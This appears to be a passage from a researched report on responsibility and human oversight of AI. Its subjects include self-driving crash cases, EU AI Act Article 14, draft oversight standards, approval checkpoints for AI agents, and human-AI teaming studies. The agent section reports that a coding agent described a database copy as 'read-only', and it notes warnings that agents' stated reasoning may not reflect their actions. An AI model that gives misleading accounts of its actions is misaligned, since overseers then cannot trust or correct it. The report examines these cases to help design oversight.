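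These articles lead to fines and other enforcement measures, but other EU and national laws determine who compensates an injured person.

ISO/IEC 42001, *Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), gives any organisation that provides or uses AI a way to organise these duties internally. An organisation that adopts it must determine its own roles in relation to its AI systems, and top management must ensure that people in relevant roles know their responsibilities and authority. Management must also assign the jobs of ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting on how well it performs. Neither job involves answering for a particular decision, such as clearing an unmarked region of a blade.

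An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists more detailed controls. Control A.3.2 covers defining and allocating AI roles according to the organisation's needs, and another covers dividing responsibilities with suppliers, partners and customers. An organisation may leave out a control if it documents its reasons. The standard also requires designated managers to approve the plan for treating AI risks and to accept the risks that remain. In the blade factory, a named manager might sign a statement that about one defect in twenty may pass unseen. An investigator would then know whom to question first, and the manager might think harder about the rule before signing.

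The term "deployer" could cause trouble for companies that follow both ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lists "AI deployers" among AI producers, next to developers and testers, and lists users under AI customers. Under the Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A company that uses an AI system could therefore be a customer under the standard and a deployer under the Act.

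Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than either of these because it changes who answers for the driving when the car takes control. In a vehicle that the government has authorised as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature is driving. That person is generally not guilty of an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. A company designated as the "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator for how the car drives, and the regulator can fine the company or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

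The user-in-charge still has duties that don't depend on how the car drives, such as having insurance. The protection also ends when the user takes control, or when the time allowed for responding to a transition demand runs out. Someone who needs 21 seconds to put down a newspaper could have a driver's legal duties again before properly understanding the traffic.

A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective to be paid. The 2024 Act was not yet fully in force when the government set a target of implementing it in the second half of 2027, so courts have had little chance to test how it divides duties.

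### Two crashes and two kinds of case

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of watching the road and taking over if necessary. A video showed her looking down at the moment of the crash. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, notes that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

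Vasquez partly fits Elish's description. She had a working brake pedal and a clear task. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause, according to Motor Authority. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its safety drivers ineffectively. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

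Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to determine that she was heading into the car's path. At 40 miles per hour, the car was then about 100 metres away. An immediate alert might have saved her. A driver who reacted in 2.7 seconds, the average in Zhang and colleagues' review of takeover studies, would have travelled 48 metres before braking and another 23 while braking hard at 7 metres per second squared. However, a car that sounded an alarm for every person near a road would sound it constantly. A useful alert depended on predicting Herzberg's path, which the system failed to do.

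The second crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, went through a stop sign at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked car. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records facts that make a strong case against McGee. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour on that road. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also testified that he understood detecting stop signs was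 his job and not the car's.

The same order contains facts that count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked car, but it gave no audible alert and didn't brake. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the feature.

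These facts are a useful test of the responsibility gap. Tesla had considerable foresight and control. It couldn't have predicted this particular crash, but it had evidence that this driver was not reliably doing his part of the task, and it could have changed the software.

In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that the jury awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo before this split. Tesla's 33% comes to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which the split didn't reduce. The verdict against Tesla therefore came to about $243 million, although the jury assigned it about half as much fault as McGee.

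| | Tempe, 2018 | Key Largo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | Safety driver working for Uber | Tesla customer |
| Their task | Watch the road and take over if necessary | Watch the road and drive safely |
| Type of case | Criminal, against the driver | Civil, against the maker |
| Outcome for the person | Guilty plea and three years' probation | 67% of the fault; settled separately with the victims |
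| Outcome for the company | Settled with the family; no criminal charges | 33% of the fault and about $243 million, under appeal |

The courts were deciding different questions, so the two outcomes are not necessarily inconsistent. The criminal court in Arizona had to resolve the charge against Vasquez and could not assign Uber a third of the fault. The jury in Florida could divide fault between Tesla and McGee even though McGee, who had already settled, was not a defendant. Because Uber settled, no jury considered how much of the fault was Uber's. The cases therefore don't show that American courts have moved from blaming drivers to blaming manufacturers.

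The Florida verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver accepts that the whole task was his. The outcome also depends on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that, in most states, a driver who sued Tesla and was found 67% at fault would collect nothing. The victims in Florida were bystanders, so McGee's share of the fault only reduced what Tesla owed them.

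The verdict is not yet a secure precedent, because Tesla disputes all of it and has appealed. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

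The appeal also concerns what Tesla should have built. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) says the victims' side argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, replies that cars that brake for obstacles outside their lane may also brake for things that aren't there, and that punishing a company for leaving out extra safety features will discourage it from offering any. Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, arguing that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products.

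The objection to automatic braking is somewhat reasonable because a false alarm can itself cause a crash. It is a much weaker objection to restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, since Tesla had already specified those roads in its manual. But the victims' own experts agreed that such a restriction would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator. The 23 strikeouts are probably the strongest evidence against Tesla. If the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot for a week, he might have learned not to rely on it, although nobody can know whether he would then have left his phone on the floor.

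Neither driver would have had a user-in-charge's protection under the British rules, because one was supervising a test car and the other a driver-assistance system. Another issue in the Florida case was the name "Autopilot". US safety regulators had found that it suggests drivers are not in control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act addresses this by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely without their attention.

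### Whether an inspector can explain for the team

Someone who investigates an accident needs explanations as well as a list of who had which task. Whether the blade inspector can explain "on behalf of the team", as Maruyama claims, depends on what the investigator wants to know:

| Question | Who could answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you pass or reject this marked region? | The inspector, from the image |
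| Why did the network mark it? | Nobody fully; the inspector can only guess |
| Why did the network miss the defect that broke the blade? | Fujitsu, in part, from training data and tests |
| Why did nobody examine that region? | Whoever told inspectors to skip unmarked regions |

The claim holds for the first question. An inspector who sees a wrinkle in the image can point to it and explain why it is dangerous, however the network found it. In effect, the inspector's explanation replaces any explanation of the network's finding, and is better. This is an advantage of the arrangement, but it applies to less than a fifth of the blade.

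The inspector can explain little about the network's own behaviour. They may look at a marked region, notice a faint shadow and assume that the network reacted to it, when it reacted to something else in the scan. This would sound like an explanation and might persuade an investigator. Fujitsu could probably explain more. Maruyama lists a lack of data for each type of defect among the system's problems, so Fujitsu might find that the network had been trained on only a few examples of the kind it missed. That explanation would be incomplete, but it would show the manufacturer which blades to check next.

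The claim is even weaker for systems whose output a person can't check. A loan officer can't check a prediction that an applicant won't repay, because the event is in the future. The officer can review the applicant's income and debts and reach an independent decision, which they can explain. But an officer who follows the prediction and afterwards cites the applicant's debts is giving a reason that may have played no part in the decision. Having a person in the team makes a decision explainable only if that person made it from evidence they could understand.

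Asking the inspector to explain everything "on behalf of the team" would also create a moral crumple zone. If a blade broke, the inspector would have to defend a missed defect they never saw and a rule they didn't write, while the people who could explain them would not have to. SC 42 could avoid this in its use cases by replacing the single line on explainability with a list of the decisions the person can explain, and naming who has to explain the others. For the blades, the manufacturer would answer for the rule about unmarked regions, and Fujitsu would answer for the network's known weaknesses.

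## What human oversight requires

Naming who must explain a decision is of little use if nobody could have changed it. A company can appoint an overseer and still have no effective oversight. For example, the lone reviewer of ten agents was responsible for approving payments and had a button to refuse them, but did not have enough time to read them.

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system's operation with the ability to understand it, intervene in it and set aside its outputs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, in which at least one person supervises the system, typically with the authority to influence how it works or what effects it has. The person can use that authority to stop the system while it runs, or later to reverse a bad decision or change the setting that produced it.

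### Control, approval and judgment

ISO/IEC TS 8200 allows a machine to be a controller, but an overseer has to be a person. For example, a program that blocks an agent's payments above a set limit is only a controller. A manager who reads a sample of a hiring system's rejections every Friday and can withdraw the system is an overseer, even though the manager doesn't control any single decision.

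"Human in the loop" usually means that the machine waits for a person to approve each decision. This is one way to organise oversight, but a person can approve decisions without reading them. Oversight also doesn't always require approval, since an operator can instead watch the machine and stop it if necessary (often called "on the loop").

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, uses different wording. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment before launch by studying the target area, choosing a weapon and setting its limits, even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. Oversight would require that someone could still intervene after launch.

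Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. There is good reason to keep the level flexible, since no single level suits both a gun that shoots down incoming missiles within seconds and a drone that searches for hours. This does not justify leaving open who sets the level.

The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, and The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional military education, treats that version as current US policy. Just Security, an online forum on security law, says an update is pending. The 2023 version doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a software agent that attacks a computer network.

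### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues think the purpose of oversight is mainly to reduce risk. An overseer can reliably reduce a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Overseers have causal power if they can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A factory worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague lacks this power if the stop button has a broken wire. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. A working button that halts the whole production line is a real option, even if the worker is reluctant to press it.

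Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The blade inspector may have full authority to reject a blade, but can't reject one for a defect in a region that nobody has opened.

Self-control includes staying attentive as well as acting freely. Suppose one person monitors a fleet of driverless cars through long, uneventful shifts. The controls work and the screens show everything, but almost anyone's mind would wander, and the overseer misses the one car that needs help.

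An overseer also has to want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A milder case is a recruitment manager who must keep a hiring system fair but also invite only the strongest candidates. These duties can conflict, because correcting an unfair ranking may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions. Designers can still make good intentions more likely by making the work more motivating and satisfying.

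Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as having causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. Investigators can use this definition to recognise a moral crumple zone. If a company blames an overseer who lacked any of the three conditions for responsibility, it is blaming someone who was not responsible. People's sense of their own responsibility may depend on similar conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and perceived a weaker causal link to the crash.

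The formula works less well for an overseer who arrives drunk. Sterz and colleagues count intoxication as a loss of self-control, so this person isn't responsible for missing an alarm, though most people would blame them anyway. The formula can be repaired by holding them responsible for drinking before the shift, when they still had control. By the same reasoning, a company that schedules a sixteen-hour shift is responsible for the resulting exhaustion, and so for some of what the overseer misses.

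It can also be hard to work out which condition failed. The Uber safety driver in Tempe had a working brake and could have seen the road, but she was looking down. Sterz and colleagues discuss "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system because not checking has had no bad consequences for some time. They say this may be a failure of self-control or of intentions. The remedy depends on which it is. If almost anyone doing that job would have stopped watching the road, Uber needed to change the job, for instance by putting a second person back in the car, but if only a careless driver would have, it needed to choose or supervise its drivers better.

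The definition doesn't specify how much of each condition is enough. An overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge, which means enough to reduce the risk, so an auditor can't tell from the definition alone whether a particular overseer meets it. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness on the grounds that different systems call for different amounts. The conditions are more useful for finding faults in an arrangement than for certifying it.

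A measure that improves oversight in one respect can harm it in another. Sterz and colleagues suggest preselecting outputs for review so that overseers have fewer to read. The blade network does this, but the inspector knows nothing about the regions it leaves out. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but if they have to file a report whenever they override the system, some will let a bad output stand to avoid defending the change.

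### Article 14, duty by duty

The current text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Providers can build them into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider of hiring software might build in a way to change rankings and instruct employers to have a second recruiter read some of the rejected applications. Under Article 26, the deployer must appoint the overseers.

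Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. The right-hand column follows Sterz and colleagues, who matched each item to their conditions:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example: a system that ranks job applicants | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Know that it handles career breaks badly; notice when it suddenly rejects many more people | Epistemic access |
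| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high score can make a weak application look strong | Epistemic access and self-control |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 isn't an 80% chance of doing the job well | Epistemic access |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite an applicant whom the system ranked last | Causal power and self-control |
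| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the ranking before it triggers any more rejection letters | Causal power and self-control |

All five requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may not need to meet every one in full. They also concern what overseers are able to do, so a hiring system could meet Article 14 even if the recruiters at one company never disagree with it. That company might then be failing in its own duties.

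Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mixing very concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. The list also singles out automation bias, although exhaustion and lack of motivation can undermine oversight too. It requires awareness of this bias, but a recruiter who knows about it may still be subject to it.

Another omission, probably easier to fix, is that Article 14(4) covers the system's output but never mentions its input. If the software fails to read the second page of a CV, a recruiter who can see only the score and its explanation may find both reasonable.

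The list includes almost nothing about fitting intentions, because the law regulates conduct, not motives. The Act's fines give companies a reason to take oversight seriously, but the overseer's incentives come from the employer. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly has a reason to accept the ranking.

### Two people for a biometric match

An extra rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

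How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10 of every 100 false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 100. If half of each checker's errors involve lookalikes who would fool anyone, both will confirm about five in 100. If the second checker copies the first, the figure stays at 10. Seeing the first checker's answer, or the system's confidence score, could push the figure towards 10, so it matters most that the two check separately, as the rule requires.

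The requirement for two people doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. An exception may be justified, such as for a lone officer looking for a missing child, but a government could write a much broader one. The rest of Article 14 still applies to systems covered by an exception.

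### When the duties start

The EU postponed these duties shortly before most of them would have taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and sets these dates:

| Type of system | When Article 14 starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
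| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already on the market |

The grace period for existing systems is generous because it covers every unit of the same type and model once the provider has lawfully put one on the market. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting Article 14, if the design stays the same. Most software changes often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

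Article 14 may not apply to the blade network. AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, but the network is a factory tool, not part of the turbine. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety. Fujitsu might struggle to show that checking for flaws that can break a blade is unrelated to safety, but it may never need the exclusion. Oversight of tools like this depends mostly on contracts and voluntary standards.

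### The European and international drafts

The European Union gives the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay. The draft European standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In February 2026, VDE still expected part 1 of the series to cover human oversight along with logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 August as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry may still change the text.

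The draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN sells the full draft and publishes its contents list, which shows how the committee has divided the subject but not what each clause requires.

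The draft puts oversight within risk management. The provider's work appears to begin with risk scenarios and a reaction timeframe, followed by the selection and documentation of measures. That is a sensible order because the time available limits what a person can do. The draft sorts measures into three categories. The examples below use the ordinary meaning of the headings, and the right-hand column shows which of Sterz and colleagues' conditions each kind of measure is most likely to strain:

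| Category | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A recruiter reads last week's rejections | Causal power: the job may already have gone to someone else |
| Alert-triggered intervention | A system asks a recruiter to look at a CV it can't read | Epistemic access: the recruiter learns only of problems the system detects |
| Continuous monitoring | An operator watches a robot, ready to stop it | Self-control: attention fades when nothing happens |

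A provider could combine alerts with the recruiter's weekly review. If the recruiter finds a type of bad rejection that never set off an alert, the provider can add an alert for it.

Another heading is "Overload and conflict". The reviewer with two hours of approvals for every hour of work is an example of overload. "Conflict" could mean two alerts that arrive together, two overseers who disagree, or an overseer whose duties clash, like the recruitment manager's. These need different measures. Simultaneous alerts need an order of priority, for example, while a disagreement needs someone to make the final decision.

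The draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so testing goes further. Both headings and the start of the next topic are on the same page, so the draft can't contain much detail about how to carry out such a test.

An overseer intervenes through four types of function: disregard, override, reverse and safe-state transition. In the hiring example, a recruiter disregards the ranking by reading the applications without it, and overrides a rejection by changing it to an invitation before anyone hears of it. If the rejection letter has already gone out, the recruiter has to reverse the decision by contacting the applicant again, which may be too late. A safe-state transition stops the system without leaving anything dangerous or half-finished, such as a batch of applicants who have received neither an invitation nor a rejection.

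For biometric systems, the draft has headings on technical measures to block the release of unreviewed identifications and on keeping reviewers independent. These are the right subjects, because a software lock is harder to bypass than an instruction, and a second reviewer adds little if the two influence each other.

Another clause concerns measures that providers leave to deployers, including "limitations on residual risk". This could be one of the most important parts of the standard, because without a limit, a provider could sell a dangerous system and simply instruct the customer to monitor it carefully.

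SC 42 has been preparing an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, since August 2023. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a Draft International Standard from November 2025, with a German enquiry that ran until 16 February 2026. DIN lists no later version. The title describes the document as guidance, so it may help a company organise oversight but is unlikely to give an auditor much to enforce. Like any ISO/IEC standard, it would create no presumption of conformity by itself. The same German committee is responsible for commenting on both drafts, which may help keep their terms consistent.

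### When nobody can intervene in time

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 covers its hardest topic, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", in about a page at most. Allowing no exceptions would rule out useful systems that act faster than people can. But if the exception is too easy to claim, any provider could avoid oversight by making its system fast.

Suppose a delivery company uses AI to assign 1,000 orders a minute to its riders, partly based on their past behaviour. If a person took ten seconds to approve each assignment, the company would need about 167 people working at once. This would be very expensive but technically feasible. By contrast, if a system decides within a tenth of a second whether to disconnect part of an electricity grid after a fault, no number of people could approve the decision in time, and waiting for them could destroy equipment.

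The delivery company doesn't need an exception for infeasibility. Article 14 already asks for measures that are proportionate, and approving every order would not be. What the company needs is a limit on how many bad decisions can build up before someone notices. Suppose a faulty update makes 2% of the assignments unfair, or 20 a minute:

| When someone notices and stops it | Unfair assignments by then |
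|---|---|
| After 5 minutes, through an alert | 100 |
| After an hour | 1,200 |
| At a daily review | 28,800 |

The company can repair most of this harm by paying the riders what they lost, so a fairly slow review may be acceptable, though it would not be if each error injured someone.

The grid system is different because restoring a hospital's power doesn't undo the outage. A person can still decide beforehand whether to switch the system on and which lines it must never disconnect. Afterwards, they can restore the power, find out what went wrong and change the settings. They can also shut the system down between faults, which would give them the stop function in Article 14(4)(e) even though they can't stop an individual disconnection.

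Whether this counts as oversight depends on the risk. Sterz and colleagues include reversing decisions and adjusting settings in their definition, and the engineer has causal power over how the system will handle the next fault, but not over the disconnection happening now. A critic could fairly object that calling both cases "oversight" lets a provider claim oversight by a person who can only watch. The objection is much weaker if the provider has to record, for each risk, whether a person can prevent the harm, limit it or only learn from it.

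When a person can't prevent a risk, protection has to come from the machine and the people who tested it. Under a good clause on infeasibility, the provider would therefore have to explain why the system can't wait for a person and what automatic safeguard takes that person's place. The clause should also bar the provider from making the engineer on duty "approve" disconnections, because the engineer would have no real control over them but would be easy to blame.

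### What approvers of AI agents have to do

Most software agents can pause for human approval, so the difficulty is deciding when they should. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Conventus Law dates its launch to 22 January 2026, and version 1.5 followed in May. The framework describes continuous human oversight of all agent activity as impractical at scale. It recommends that organisations instead choose checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval.

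Checkpoints can cover high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message. They can also cover unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

IMDA also gives advice on how to ask for approval. A request should be short and clear and state the risk, because few people can find the danger in a long log. A yes or no may be enough for access to a database, but it may be better to let the person edit an agent's plan before approving it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for either approving or rejecting. Agreeing with the agent then takes as much writing as refusing, which avoids the problem Sterz and colleagues describe, where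 only an override creates paperwork.

In the framework's example from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, a coding agent called CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. This spares engineers many repeated requests, but one approval may authorise runs months later that nobody reviews. The agent therefore has a monitor that requests fresh approval when a familiar command looks suspicious, and the engineer relies on it to detect problems in those later runs.

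CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In one example, it describes a database backup as "a read-only operation" because the command leaves the original unmodified. This is true of the original, but the command also writes a complete copy of the data to another folder, where someone else might be able to read it. A user who trusts the "read-only" description could miss this. Plain explanations probably do improve epistemic access for people who can't read the command. But when the explanation comes from the system under oversight, users should have a second source of information about any important risk, such as a fixed warning whenever a command copies a whole database.

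Another of IMDA's examples is X0PA, a software company that keeps human checkpoints at the shortlisting and final selection stages of recruitment. It shows recruiters a matching score, along with reasons that help them review the ranking. However, Sterz and colleagues warn that a score can act as an anchor and lead people to notice mostly the evidence that fits it. Recruiters could avoid this by reading at least some applications before they see the score, though they would save less time.

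IMDA expects organisations to choose approvers who know the subject and train them to recognise common failures. Someone who can't program can approve an agent's code without being able to judge whether it is robust. IMDA also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so an approver shouldn't accept a plan just because the reasoning sounds good.

Organisations should check whether approvers are still paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate is hard to interpret alone, because it may mean that people approve everything or that the agent makes few mistakes. If an agent makes one mistake in 100 actions, a perfect reviewer would override only that one. The framework notes that people tire of alerts, but its guidance on oversight sets no limit on how many requests one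 person should handle.

IMDA suggests that the system refuse an agent's action by default if no approver is available or the organisation has no approval rule for that action. This is a good rule for payments and deletions, but it is riskier when an agent is halfway through moving a database.

The United States has nothing as specific yet. NIST (2026) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, but the announcement sets no duties for human approvers. NIST also asked for comments on agent security and on agents' identity and authorisation and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, planned listening sessions with people from finance, healthcare and education.

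Work on identity and authorisation could matter a great deal to human overseers. If an agent logs in with an employee's account, the records may show that the employee deleted a file when the agent did it. An approver also needs to know which agent is asking, on whose behalf, and whether that person was entitled to give the order. Otherwise, they may read a payment request carefully, find nothing wrong, and approve it for someone who had no right to ask.

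## What experiments show about people working with and overseeing AI

An approver may know which agent is making a request, and on whose behalf, and still miss what is wrong with it. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with AI systems. The results bear on whether a person and an AI system together do better than the better of the two alone, and on whether a person overseeing an AI system catches its errors. The answers to these two questions can differ, because an overseer may lower a system's average score with needless corrections but still prevent a fatal error.

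### Whether a team beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (effect size -0.23).

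The effect size (Hedges' g) is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. This puts results as different as error rates and quality ratings on one scale. Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points and the better party averages 70. An effect of -0.23 means the team averages 67.7. If the scores follow a bell curve, the team would score higher than the better party in about 44 of 100 random comparisons. The loss is small, but a company that pays for both a person and an AI system presumably hoped for a gain.

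The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because researchers identify the better party after seeing the results. If a person and an AI system are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the team then has to beat that score. A manager who has to choose between them in advance may not know which would do better.

The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (-0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed an average gain of 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain is not. It is based on only 34 results, and the data are compatible with a small loss. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks contain a lot of routine work that AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole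 decision, and the person made the final choice.

It also mattered who was stronger. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was stronger, the combination fell well short of it (-0.54). One experiment in the review found both patterns, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
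| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, participants could have scored 69% by choosing the AI's answer over their own at random about 78% of the time, so their score isn't evidence that they knew when the AI was wrong. With the birds, they scored above 81%, the most that random choice could have achieved, so they must have known at least some of the time which answer to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on themselves. If so, people will find it harder to improve on AI systems as the systems overtake them at more tasks.

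*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human judges who check AI output, notes that the review's experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. This gave some reason to hope that newer models would bring better results. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the earlier pattern again in an almost entirely new set of studies, all on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People did better with generative AI than alone (0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (-0.35). This loss looks larger than the one from 2024, though the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to -0.20 without the outlying experiments.

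Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis tested the AI alone. Most of this research can therefore show whether AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's results, which an employer paying for an overseer needs to know. Teams did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is weak evidence for dividing the work, as the blade factory does, because those experiments may also differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features without correcting for the chance that some would look important by luck.

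The 2026 analysis is also an example of lightly supervised AI work. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model from another company checked 30 more. The second model agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude a paper after a full reading, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. The analysis agrees with the conventional review from 2024, which is reassuring, but some caution is warranted until outsiders have checked more of it.

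### Bainbridge's ironies

Average performance matters less for an overseer whose main job is to step in when the system fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation can make people worse at that job. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where computers ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong.

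Bainbridge's central point is that automation removes the practice operators need in order to take over from it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may now perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators take over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. They might therefore respond promptly and still do the wrong thing, whereas the danger in the take-over experiments with cars was that drivers would respond too late.

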